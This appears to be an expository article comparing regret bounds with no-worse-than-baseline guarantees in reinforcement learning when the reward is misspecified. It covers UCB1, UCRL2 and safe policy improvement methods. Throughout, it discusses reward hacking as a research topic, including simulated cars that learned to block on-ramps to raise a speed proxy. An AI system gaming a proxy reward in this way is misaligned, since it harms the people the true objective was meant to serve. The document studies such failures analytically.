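# Regret against the best policy and guarantees of no worse than a baseline when the reward is wrong

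## What are the two guarantees, and how do they differ?

Regret and baseline guarantees are two ways of judging a system that learns to make decisions. Regret is the gap between what the system achieves and what the best possible way of acting would have achieved. A baseline guarantee ensures that the system does at least as well as some way of acting already in use, such as the current website, the current dosing schedule, or ordinary human driving. Regret is the standard measure in the theory of bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it does not know. Baseline guarantees matter most to people who are thinking of replacing something that already works.

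Both guarantees require a reward, a number that measures how well the learning system is doing, and designers often specify the wrong one. How useful each guarantee remains after such a mistake depends on what it compares.

### Policies, rewards and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which an agent takes an action, the environment responds with a new observation, and the agent uses that observation to choose its next action. In the simplest version, the observation reveals the whole state of the environment. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function R assigns a number to each pair of state and action. The return J_R(π) is the expected reward that π collects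 under R, summed or averaged over time. Most authors discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it as

μ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ],

where the term in braces counts 1 whenever the policy is in state s and takes action a, and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one; some authors leave it out and work with discounted counts instead. With the shares in hand, the return is a weighted average of rewards:

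J_R(π) = Σ_{s,a} μ_π(s,a) · R(s,a).

The return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, and most of the results in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) depend on this fact. It follows that if two policies have different returns, the whole difference comes from states and actions that they visit at different rates.

So far R could be any reward function. The true reward expresses what people care about, and the learner usually has no access to it. The proxy reward is the one the learner optimises, which it has either been given or learned. A website that places adverts can count clicks, but Lattimore and Szepesvári point out in *Bandit Algorithms* that the real objective is rarely just clicks; user satisfaction, diversity, freshness and fairness matter too. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on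 the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition.

### An example with four actions

In this example, a system chooses once among four actions, A to D. There is only one state and one step, so the occupancy measure is the list of action probabilities. The baseline policy π0, which is already in use, mostly picks A. (Other authors call it the behaviour, base or reference policy.) The numbers are invented, and the results are calculated from them, not taken from the literature.

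| Action | Baseline probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.01 | 1.0 | −2 |

The proxy is roughly right about A, B and C and badly wrong about D. If the actions were adverts and the proxy counted clicks, D might be a misleading advert that people click on and then feel cheated by.

The baseline's return under the proxy is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.547. Under the true reward it is 0.538. The two figures are close, even though the proxy overrates D by 3 points, because the baseline chooses D only 1% of the time. Somebody who checked the proxy only against the baseline's overall return would therefore see little wrong with it.

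### The identity that links the two measures

Write π* for the best policy under some reward R. The regret of a policy π is J_R(π*) − J_R(π). Its improvement over the baseline is J_R(π) − J_R(π0), and a negative value is a loss against the baseline. Adding and subtracting the baseline's return in the definition of regret gives

regret of π = [J_R(π*) − J_R(π0)] − [J_R(π) − J_R(π0)].

The left-hand bracket is the room for improvement, which is also the baseline's own regret. The right-hand bracket is the improvement of π over the baseline. In words:

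regret of π = room for improvement − improvement of π over the baseline.

For the example, with all returns computed from the table above:

| Policy | Proxy regret | Proxy improvement | True regret | True improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline π0 | 0.453 | 0 | 0.262 | 0 |
| Always A | 0.5 | −0.047 | 0.3 | −0.038 |
| Always B | 0.3 | 0.153 | 0 | 0.262 |
| Always C | 0.7 | −0.247 | 0.6 | −0.338 |
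| Always D | 0 | 0.453 | 2.8 | −2.538 |

In every row, regret and improvement under the same reward add up to the same number, 0.453 for the proxy and 0.262 for the true reward. This sum is the room for improvement, which does not depend on π. For a fixed reward and environment, a policy with less regret therefore has more improvement, so the two measures rank all policies identically. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) similarly states that maximising expected return is equivalent to minimising regret.

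The identity also converts one guarantee into the other. A policy is no worse than the baseline exactly when its regret is no larger than the room for improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) calls such a policy safe, and its bound on the policy's shortfall from the optimum is never larger than the baseline's own shortfall. Conversely, if regret is at most ε, the improvement is at least the room minus ε, which is positive only if the baseline left more room than ε. A learner with a regret of 0.3 may therefore improve on a poor system but do worse than a nearly optimal one.

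The literature often uses "regret" for both measures. Lattimore and Szepesvári define regret relative to any chosen policy, or relative to the best member of a set of policies, the competitor class. If the class contains every policy, this is regret in the usual sense; if it contains only π0, it is the loss against the baseline. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) describe their requirement to stay near a company's default strategy as a constraint on the regret to that default. Below, "regret" without a qualifier means the shortfall from the best policy.

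### Missed gains and losses

Since the rankings agree, the practical difference under a known reward is the threshold for success. Zero regret requires an optimal policy, whereas a policy has zero improvement if it only matches the baseline. A policy that chooses between A and B by coin toss has a true return of 0.65, which is 0.15 below the best and 0.112 above the baseline.

Definitions of a bad proxy differ in the same way. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if the policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the true optimum. Laidlaw and colleagues use the base policy as the threshold, reasoning that a designer whose optimised policy does worse than that would have been better off keeping the base policy. Suppose D had a true reward of 0.7 instead of −2. The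 proxy would still lead the learner to choose D over B, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues would call it misspecified. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the result reward hacking, because 0.7 is more than the baseline earns. Skalse and colleagues are stricter than both, and call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders.

The right threshold depends on what a shortfall means to the people affected. If the example had a fifth action, E, with a true reward of 3.338 that nobody had discovered, the regret of continuing with the baseline would be 2.8, the same as the true regret of always choosing D in the original table. In the first case, people live as before and miss an opportunity they have never heard of. In the second, their reward falls from 0.538 to −2. Regret alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but the improvement over the baseline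 does, since it is 0 in the first and −2.538 in the second.

Experiments show the same split. Laidlaw and colleagues used a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Cars trained on the proxy learned to block the highway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the highway fast but left the cars on the ramps stuck. The true return, in thousands, was −2.28 for a base policy modelled on human driving, −57.38 for the policy trained on the proxy, and −0.93 for a policy trained on the true reward. If the last of these stands in for the best policy, the identity splits a regret of 56.45 into 1.35 of missed gain over the base policy and 55.10 of loss against it. In their pandemic simulator, where a policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out political costs, the same calculation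 gives a regret of 26.92, of which 9.61 is missed gain. Missed gain is therefore more than a third of the regret in the pandemic simulator, but only about 2% in the traffic simulator.

Missed gains still matter. Lattimore and Szepesvári mention that the US Food and Drug Administration encourages adaptive trials because without them doctors may withhold effective drugs until long after the evidence is in. A patient who dies for lack of such a drug is the victim of a missed gain. And a loss against the baseline counts as harm only by comparison with what one had, so any flaw in the baseline carries over to the comparison. Still, people who run a working system tend to care about the asymmetry between losses and missed gains. Wu and colleagues imagine a company that wants to experiment with its web page but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. It needs the cash for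 its operations now, and revenue from a better page in five years would come too late.

### What one has to know

Computing a policy's regret requires the return of the best policy, which is unknown because that policy has not been found. Theorists instead prove upper bounds on regret from assumptions about the environment. Sometimes the maximum possible reward is enough to give a crude bound. For example, if no reward can exceed 1, a policy that earns 0.8 has a regret of at most 0.2.

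The baseline's return is easier to find than the new policy's, because the baseline has already been in use. Wu and colleagues at first assume that the learner knows the baseline's return, which they consider reasonable for a long-used default, and they later show that having to learn it is no great hindrance. A guarantee before deployment requires estimating the new policy's return from records that the baseline produced, and a thousand records of the example's baseline contain action D only about ten times. For this reason, most baseline guarantees are statistical. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states the usual form, known as safe policy improvement, in which the new policy does no worse than the old one, up to an admissible loss ζ, with a high probability set by a confidence parameter δ.

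When the true reward is hidden, people who have lived with the baseline system also know something about how well it serves them, even if they could not write down a reward function, but they have no such experience of the best policy.

### When the reward or the environment is uncertain

The rankings agreed because the room for improvement was one fixed number. When several rewards or environments are possible, the identity holds for each possibility separately, but the room for improvement differs between them, so it no longer cancels in comparisons between policies.

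A cautious designer may consider the worst case. When the reward is uncertain, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) finds each policy's largest regret across all feasible reward functions and chooses the policy for which it is smallest. This criterion, minimax regret, goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. Murphy gives the corresponding definition for an unknown environment. Petrik and colleagues treat the reward as known and the environment as uncertain, and instead choose the policy whose smallest improvement over the baseline is largest.

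These criteria can disagree. Suppose the designers of the four-action system know that the real reward is one of the two columns in the first table, but not which. Always choosing B has a largest regret of 0.30 and a smallest improvement of 0.153. A policy that chooses B nine times in ten and D once has a largest regret of 0.28 and a smallest improvement of −0.018. The mixture is better by worst-case regret, because sometimes choosing D reduces the regret if D really is worth 1.0. Always choosing B is better by worst-case improvement, because the mixture may leave people worse off than before.

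A designer who maximizes worst-case improvement over a baseline will often keep the baseline. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) studies whom to treat when hidden factors may have distorted the data, and handles the two criteria separately. When any policy is allowed, the one with the best worst-case improvement keeps the baseline's decision if the range of treatment effects compatible with the data includes zero.

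All this assumes that the designers have listed the true reward among the possibilities. In the harder case, they have a single proxy, which is wrong, and they prove their guarantee for that proxy. Always choosing D then has zero proxy regret and a proxy improvement of 0.453, the maximum possible, but by the true reward it is the worst available policy on both measures. The same thing can happen with language models. In best-of-n sampling, a model drafts n answers and a learned reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the chosen answer scores at least as well as a fresh draft with probability n/(n + 1), or 99% for n = 99, while the regret in true reward can grow with the square root of n.

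Under any single reward, the identity links the two measures, so a wrong reward cannot undermine one for a given policy without undermining the other. If they fare differently, the difference must come from the methods used to obtain them. A method that seeks the best policy produces different behaviour from one that departs from the baseline only where the evidence allows. Which of the two guarantees, when proved for the proxy, still implies anything about the true reward?

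## How is a regret bound proved, and what does it assume?

An upper bound on regret holds only as long as its assumptions about the rewards and the environment do.

### Cumulative regret in a bandit problem

The simplest proofs concern the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A learner has K options, or arms, and picks one in each of n rounds. Arm i gives a random reward between 0 and 1 with an unknown mean μ_i, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it picked. It must therefore explore arms it knows little about while exploiting the one that has given the best rewards so far. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to 1933 work on clinical trials, where the arms are treatments and each round is a patient.

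A learner changes its policy as it goes along, so theorists add up its shortfalls over the rounds. Let μ* be the mean of the best arm, Δ_i = μ* − μ_i the gap of arm i, and T_i(n) the number of times the learner picks arm i. Then

cumulative regret after n rounds = Σ_i Δ_i · E[T_i(n)].

To limit the regret, it is enough to limit how often the learner picks each of the worse arms.

Suppose two arms give average rewards of 0.55 and 0.45. Always picking the worse arm leads to an expected regret of 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, and choosing by coin toss leads to 500. Both totals grow in proportion to the number of rounds, n, because neither rule uses the rewards it observes. If regret grows more slowly than n, the average regret per round shrinks to zero, so *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats slower-than-linear growth as equivalent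 to convergence to optimal play. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that a rule which usually picks the best-looking arm but explores at random with a fixed probability still has linear regret, because it keeps losing reward to exploration at the same rate.

### The upper-confidence-bound algorithm

Auer and colleagues proved a much better bound for a simple algorithm, UCB1. It picks every arm once. After that, in each round t, it computes an index for every arm,

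index of arm i = average reward of arm i so far + √(2 ln t / s),

where s is the number of times it has already picked arm i, and it picks the arm with the highest index.

The added term is the half-width of a confidence interval. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality implies that the average of s bounded random rewards exceeds its mean by more than √(2 ln t / s) with probability at most 1/t⁴, and the same limit applies to the probability that it falls short by that much. The index is therefore roughly the highest mean still plausible given the data. It falls as the learner gathers data on an arm and rises slowly while the learner chooses other arms.

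Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe the general principle as optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner lists the environments consistent with the data, picks the most favourable one, and does what would be optimal there. If the optimism is justified, the learner has no regret, and if not, it collects data that will correct its estimate.

The proof turns this into a count. If UCB1 picks a worse arm i in round t, at least one of these statements must be true:

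- The average of the best arm is below its mean by at least the half-width.
- The average of arm i is above its mean by at least the half-width.
- The gap Δ_i is smaller than twice the half-width for arm i.

If all three were false, the index of the best arm would be above μ*, the index of arm i would be below μ*, and UCB1 would not have picked arm i. A gap smaller than twice the half-width becomes impossible once the learner has picked arm i at least 8 ln n / Δ_i² times. The two remaining statements describe failures of the confidence intervals. Adding up their probabilities over all rounds and all possible numbers of picks gives at most 3.3 further picks. With one more for rounding up,

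E[T_i(n)] ≤ 8 ln n / Δ_i² + 4.3.

Multiplying by the gap and adding over the worse arms gives the regret bound, Σ_i (8 ln n / Δ_i + 4.3 Δ_i).

Auer and colleagues used arms with mean rewards of 0.55 and 0.45 as one of their hard test cases. The gap is 0.1, so with n = 10,000 the leading term is 8 × 9.21 / 0.1, or about 737. The table, calculated from the theorem, compares the bound with the regret of the two rules that learn nothing.

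| Rounds | Always the worse arm | Coin toss | Bound for UCB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 553 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 737 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 921 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1,106 |

From 10,000 rounds to a million, the regret from choosing arms by coin toss grows a hundredfold, while the bound grows by 50%. But at 10,000 rounds the bound is still higher than the coin toss's regret, and below about 7,100 rounds it is higher than the regret from always picking the worse arm, so every strategy satisfies it.

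Part of this is slack in the proof. A more complicated algorithm in the same paper, UCB2, brings the factor 8 arbitrarily close to 1/2, but with a larger constant term. The logarithm itself cannot be removed, because Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any algorithm that does well on every bandit problem must, in the long run, keep picking each worse arm at a logarithmic rate. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's version of the argument compares the original problem with one in which the worse arm is slightly better than the best one. A learner that has tried that arm too rarely cannot tell the two problems apart, so it would do badly in one of them. If the two arms in the example give rewards of either 0 or 1, this lower bound is about 5 ln n, compared with UCB1's upper bound of 80 ln n.

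### The worst case over all gaps

The bound 8 ln n / Δ rises without limit as the gap shrinks, although confusing two nearly equal arms adds little regret. But an arm with gap Δ can add at most nΔ to the regret. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the two bounds are equal at a gap of 0.086, where each is about 858. With K arms, the same reasoning limits the regret of UCB to the order of √(Kn ln n), whatever the gaps. A later algorithm, MOSS, removes the logarithm, giving a bound of order √(Kn).

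That rate is the best possible. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, restate the matching lower bound. For every algorithm and every n ≥ K, there is a bandit problem on which the regret is at least √(Kn)/20. In the hard problems, every arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one, which does so with probability 1/2 + ε. It takes about 1/ε² picks of an arm to notice the difference. If ε is about √(K/n), the learner has too few rounds to do this for all K arms, so it loses about ε per round, or about √(Kn) in total.

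### Environments with several states

A bad pick in a bandit loses only one round's reward. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends on the current state and the action, so a bad action can also take the learner somewhere it needs many steps to get back from. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this danger by the diameter, d. The diameter is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest.

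Their algorithm, UCRL2, applies optimism to whole environments and works in episodes. At the start of each episode, it estimates mean rewards and transition probabilities from its records and forms the set of all environments within confidence limits of these estimates. It then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for the most favourable environment in the set. It follows this policy until it has doubled its visits to some state-action pair, then starts a new episode.

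If the true environment is in the set, the average reward that the optimistic model predicts is at least as high as the best one truly achievable, apart from a small computing error. The regret of an episode is therefore at most the difference between prediction and result, which comes from errors in the estimates. An error in a transition probability matters in proportion to how much more one state is worth than another. This difference cannot exceed d, because a learner in the worse state could travel to the better one in d steps on average and would forgo a reward of at most 1 per step. The errors shrink with the square root of the number of visits. Summing them gives the bound for n steps, S states and K actions, which holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

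regret ≤ 34 · d · S · √(K n ln(n/δ)).

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can keep its regret below 0.015 · √(d S K n) on every environment of a given size. The upper and lower bounds are far apart in practice. With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound exceeds n, the largest possible regret, until about 12 billion steps have passed. At that point the lower bound is about 73,000.

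Later work has mostly closed the gap between the rates. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, replace the diameter d with the span, which is the largest difference in total reward that the starting state can make under the best policy. The span is never larger than d. Up to logarithms, the optimal rate is then the square root of span · S · K · n. Only one earlier algorithm reached this rate with feasible computation, and it needed at least span¹⁰ · S⁴⁰ · K²⁰ steps before the rate applied. With ten states, ten actions and a span of 1, that is 10⁶⁰ steps. Zamir and colleagues reduce the requirement to span² · S³ · K, or 10,000 steps in the same case, leaving out constants and logarithms. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*,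 raise the lower bound's coefficient from 0.015 to as much as 0.0291 for large environments.

### Regret during learning and regret of the final policy

Cumulative regret is the gap in expected reward between the best arm and the arm the learner chooses, summed over every round. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) contrast a trial on severely ill patients, where each wrong treatment matters, with the testing of a skin cream, where only the formula that goes on sale matters. For problems like the second, they use simple regret, which is the gap for only the arm the learner recommends at the end.

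A bound on cumulative regret yields one on simple regret. If the learner recommends each arm with a probability equal to its share of the picks, the expected simple regret is the cumulative regret divided by n. For the two arms above, this is at most 737/10,000, or 0.074. The reverse does not hold, and Bubeck and colleagues prove that the lower the cumulative regret an algorithm guarantees, the higher the simple regret it must have on some problems. An algorithm with logarithmic cumulative regret rarely tries the worse arms, so its chance of a wrong recommendation falls only as a power of n. If the learner instead picks each of the two arms 5,000 times, the chance that the worse one has the higher average reward is below one in ten billion, but the cumulative regret is 500.

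The person who receives the recommendation may not know how good it is. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) describes simple regret as unverifiable, because the algorithm does not have to check that its performance reaches any set level.

### The observed reward must be the one that matters

The proof for UCB1 requires the averages of the observed rewards to approach the means that define the regret. If the learner observes clicks, the theorem bounds regret measured in clicks. If UCB1 runs for 10,000 rounds on the four-action example and observes the proxy reward, the theorem implies that its proxy regret is at most 505. This bound comes from limits on how often UCB1 picks A, B and C, and those limits also imply that it picks D, whose true reward is −2, more than 8,700 times on average.

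Small errors do less damage. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) allows the observed reward for any action to be off by up to ε, and this adds a term proportional to ε to its regret bound. In the four-action example, the error on D alone would require ε to be 3, which is more than the whole range of true rewards.

Some regret bounds also drop the assumption that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse an adversary who sets the rewards in every round. Exp3, an algorithm that randomises its picks, has regret of at most √(2nK ln K) against the best single arm, provided that the adversary does not react to its picks. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, this is 167, well below the bound for UCB1. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) extends the idea to environments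 with several states that restart after a fixed number of steps, and reaches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. But in both settings, regret is defined by the same rewards that the learner observes, so a bound that holds for arbitrary rewards still offers no protection when those rewards are wrong.

### The learner must be able to leave every state

If the learner can enter a state it cannot leave, the diameter is infinite and the UCRL2 bound guarantees nothing. Jaksch and colleagues think a finite diameter is probably necessary for any interesting bound against the optimal policy, since exploration may lead the learner into a bad part of the environment. Using the span instead relaxes this requirement only a little. The span can stay finite when the learner cannot return to some states, but the standard theory then requires that every policy eventually leave those states for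 good.

Zamir and colleagues also study γ-regret, a measure that needs no such condition. It compares the reward in each step with what the best policy could achieve from the learner's current state. γ-regret can therefore grow slowly in any environment, but it is less meaningful, because a learner that has entered a trap adds no further γ-regret if it does as well as possible inside the trap. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) obtains slower-than-linear regret in environments with irreversible steps, but only by letting the learner ask for help.

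### Exploration must be affordable

Every bound described so far allows the learner to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. Suppose UCB1 observes the true reward in the four-action example, and all rewards lie between −2 and 0.8. With the rewards rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, the theorem allows up to 78 picks of D in 10,000 rounds, which would add 218 to the regret on the original scale. This is small by the standards of the theory, but whether it is tolerable depends on what D does to people. If a single trial of D would be a disaster, the bound does not protect against it.

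*Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers environments in which playing optimally does not remove all doubt about what is optimal. In these environments, a learner whose regret grows slower than linearly, and which changes its policy less and less often, will still have infinitely many episodes of exploration.

The losses tend to come early. Garivier and colleagues prove that regret at first grows almost linearly, because the learner has too little data to tell the arms apart. Growth becomes logarithmic only in the last phase, which applications with many arms may never reach. The bound limits only total regret, so it places no useful limit on the first hundred or thousand rounds. It also usually limits only the average over many possible runs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that for UCB the probability of regret proportional to the number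 of rounds, n, falls only as a power of n, so a few runs go much worse than the average.

Someone who already has a working system may reject a bandit algorithm because of its early losses. Wu and colleagues' imaginary company hesitates to use standard bandit algorithms because they experiment "wildly" at the start. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) names health care, marketing and finance as fields where such losses have held back the algorithms' use. Conservative bandit algorithms keep the running total of rewards close to what the baseline would have earned, from the first round on.

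## How is a guarantee of no worse than the baseline proved, and what does it cost?

Keeping the baseline guarantees doing no worse than it, so the difficulty is to change something and keep that guarantee. Most methods for this work offline: the learner receives a fixed set of records, usually collected while the baseline was running, and must return a new policy without trying it out. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) is motivated by software that runs on many devices and cannot be patched quickly, and by fields like crop management, where the effect of a decision may take years to show. In either case, a bad update could do harm for a long time before anyone replaced it.

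In symbols, safe policy improvement means finding a policy π such that

P( J(π) ≥ J(π0) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where J is the return in the true environment, ζ is the slack, or permitted loss, and δ allows for misleading records, which no method can rule out. In the four-action example, a user who sets both to 0.05 wants a policy with a proxy return of at least 0.497, and will put up with a worse one in one case out of twenty. Since π0 itself meets the condition, a method is only worth having if it also finds improvements.

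### Testing a candidate on held-out data

In the simplest method, the learner chooses a candidate policy using one part of the records and tests it on the rest. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published a version in 2015 called high-confidence policy improvement. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses the same kind of rule for self-driving cars. The system adopts the candidate if a lower confidence bound on its return, computed from the test data, is above the current policy's estimated return. Otherwise it keeps the current policy.

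Importance sampling is the usual way to estimate the candidate policy's return from the baseline's records. It multiplies each recorded reward by π(a)/π0(a), where π(a) is the candidate's probability of choosing the recorded action a and π0(a) is the baseline's. If the candidate is three times as likely as the baseline to choose an action, each reward recorded for that action is multiplied by three.

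Suppose the four-action system has 1,000 records, which match the baseline's probabilities exactly, and holds back 500 for testing. For the policy that always chooses B, the 95% lower bound on the proxy return, based on the normal distribution, is 0.62. This is above the baseline's 0.547, so B passes. For the policy that always chooses D, the test uses only five records, each weighted by 100. The lower bound is 0.27, so D fails. It would pass with about 1,300 test records.

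A learner that picks the candidate with the highest average reward in the first half of the data will pick D. D then fails the test, so the system keeps using the baseline, although B would have passed. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) point out that when effects are small compared with the noise, a policy that looks safe on one half of the data often fails on the other. One could instead test every candidate on all the data, but correcting for so many tests weakens each one. Their method limits how strongly the choice of policy can depend on any single record, so they can choose and test on the same data with a modest correction. They used it at a technology company to target text messages, aiming to keep more users without a large rise in messaging costs. It certified a policy up to 300% more often than other methods with the same guarantee, and the gains were up to 150% larger.

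Importance sampling needs no model of the environment, but it works poorly for long sequences of decisions because the ratios multiply. If the four-action choice came up ten times in a row, a policy that always chooses B would match only one recorded sequence in about 170,000, and that sequence would have a weight of about 170,000. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) note that the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the number of steps, and that the normal distribution, on which Thomas and his co-authors relied, is a poor approximation when there are few recorded sequences.

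### Comparing both policies in the same possible world

A held-out test accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole. Petrik and colleagues wanted a policy that departs from the baseline in states where the data are good and follows it elsewhere. They estimate from the records where each action leads, and limit the error of each estimate. All the environments within these limits form a set of possible worlds, which contains the true one with high probability. Their method then solves

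maximise over π the minimum over possible worlds M of [ J(π, M) − J(π0, M) ].

The baseline scores exactly 0 in every world, so the policy with the highest worst-case score gets at least 0 in every world in the set. If the true world is in the set, that policy is therefore guaranteed to do no worse than the baseline, with no error term.

Both returns in the subtraction come from the same world. The more common test compares the new policy's return in its worst world with the baseline's return in its best world, which may be a different one. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which the optimal policy and the baseline do the same thing in a state with very uncertain consequences, and differ only in an earlier state that the model describes precisely.

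| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 11 | −9 |
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Improvement | 1 | 1 |

The common test compares the optimal policy's worst result, −9, with the baseline's best, +10, so it rejects the optimal policy even though that policy is better by 1 in both worlds. The baseline would fail the same test against itself, because its worst result is −10. Comparing the policies within each world avoids this problem by cancelling the differences between worlds that affect both policies equally.

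If the environment is known, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but maximizing the worst-case improvement over the baseline may require a randomized one. In another example from the same paper, the learner chooses between two actions. The table gives the returns, assuming the learner acts as well as possible afterwards.

| Policy | Return in world 1 | Return in world 2 | Smallest improvement |
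|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Coin toss between them | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

Action 1 gains nothing in world 2, and action 2 gains nothing in world 1, so no deterministic policy guarantees any improvement here. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss is a hedge that gains 1/2 on average in either world.

Theorem 5 of the paper covers regret and safety together. Let ē(π) be the average error limit over the states and actions that π visits in the true world, and let R_max be the largest possible reward in absolute value. The solution is safe, and

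regret of the solution ≤ min{ 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² · (ē(π*) + ē(π0)), regret of π0 }.

The second term in the braces restates the safety guarantee. The first follows because regret equals the true improvement of π* over π0 minus the solution's true improvement. The solution's true improvement is at least its worst-case improvement, which is at least the worst-case improvement of π*, because the solution maximises this quantity. The regret is therefore at most the true improvement of π* minus its worst-case improvement. That difference can be large only if the returns of π* or π0 vary a lot between possible worlds, and the error limits restrict how much they vary.

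The bound depends only on errors in the states that the optimal policy and the baseline visit. Simply optimising for the estimated environment would give a bound that depends on the largest error in any state, and the resulting policy might not be safe. But the first term is often too large to be useful. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and average error limits of 0.01, it is 3.6, while returns can range only from −10 to 10. To get error limits that small in an environment with 25 states and 4 actions, with δ = 0.05, the paper's formula requires about 500,000 records of each action in each state. With less data, the theorem may guarantee nothing beyond safety.

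The problem is also NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for every case would yield one for every problem in NP. Even finding the worst world for a single given policy is NP-hard, because that world has to be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline, and the same transitions affect both. If the consequences of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, the baseline's return is the same in every possible world, and the problem becomes a standard robust optimisation problem that can be solved quickly. Petrik and colleagues use this assumption as an approximation, arguing that a system in long use has produced plenty of data about its own actions. In their tests on a customer-interaction problem and on battery trading, the approximation usually improved on the baseline more than the standard methods did. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline sometimes takes every action,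 the approximation assumes away all the uncertainty, and the learner again treats its estimates as correct.

Petrik and colleagues treat the true reward as known, so their possible worlds differ only in what an action leads to, not in how good the result is. They say the method extends easily to estimated rewards, and Laroche and colleagues do include estimation error in the rewards. But both groups mean the error that comes from averaging the recorded rewards. If the records contain clicks and people care about something else, the reward is wrong in the same way in every possible world.

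### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues replaced the hard optimisation with a simple rule in a method called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). The user sets a threshold N∧, and the learner counts how often each action was taken in each state in the records. If an action's count is below the threshold, the learner copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold. Because this changes the value of other states, the learner repeats the step until the policy stops changing.

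With 1,000 records of the four-action system, the expected counts are 600, 300, 90 and 10. The results under the proxy are as follows.

| Threshold | Actions copied | New policy | Proxy improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | always D | 0.453 |
| 50 | D | B 99%, D 1% | 0.156 |
| 100 | C and D | B 90%, C 9%, D 1% | 0.120 |
| 500 | B, C and D | the baseline | 0 |

A higher threshold makes the learner more cautious, so it improves less on the baseline. The rule also keeps rarely recorded actions even when the data suggest they are bad. At a threshold of 100, the policy still chooses C 9% of the time, although 90 records show that it is worse than B. A variant lets the learner lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it. The variant lacks the safety proof, but it was safer and performed better in most of the experiments.

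The theorem for the original rule gives the slack that a threshold buys. For S states, K actions and a largest possible return V_max, the new policy is safe with probability 1 − δ for

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N∧) · ln(2SK·2^S/δ) ) − predicted improvement,

where the last term is the improvement over the baseline in the estimated environment. The square root limits how wrong the estimates can be. If the predicted improvement is larger than this possible error, ζ is negative, and the theorem guarantees a real gain. In the earlier bound for optimising in the estimated environment, the least-recorded action determined the error, and one action that nobody had tried was enough to make the bound useless. Here the user chooses N∧, and the actions below it stay as they were.

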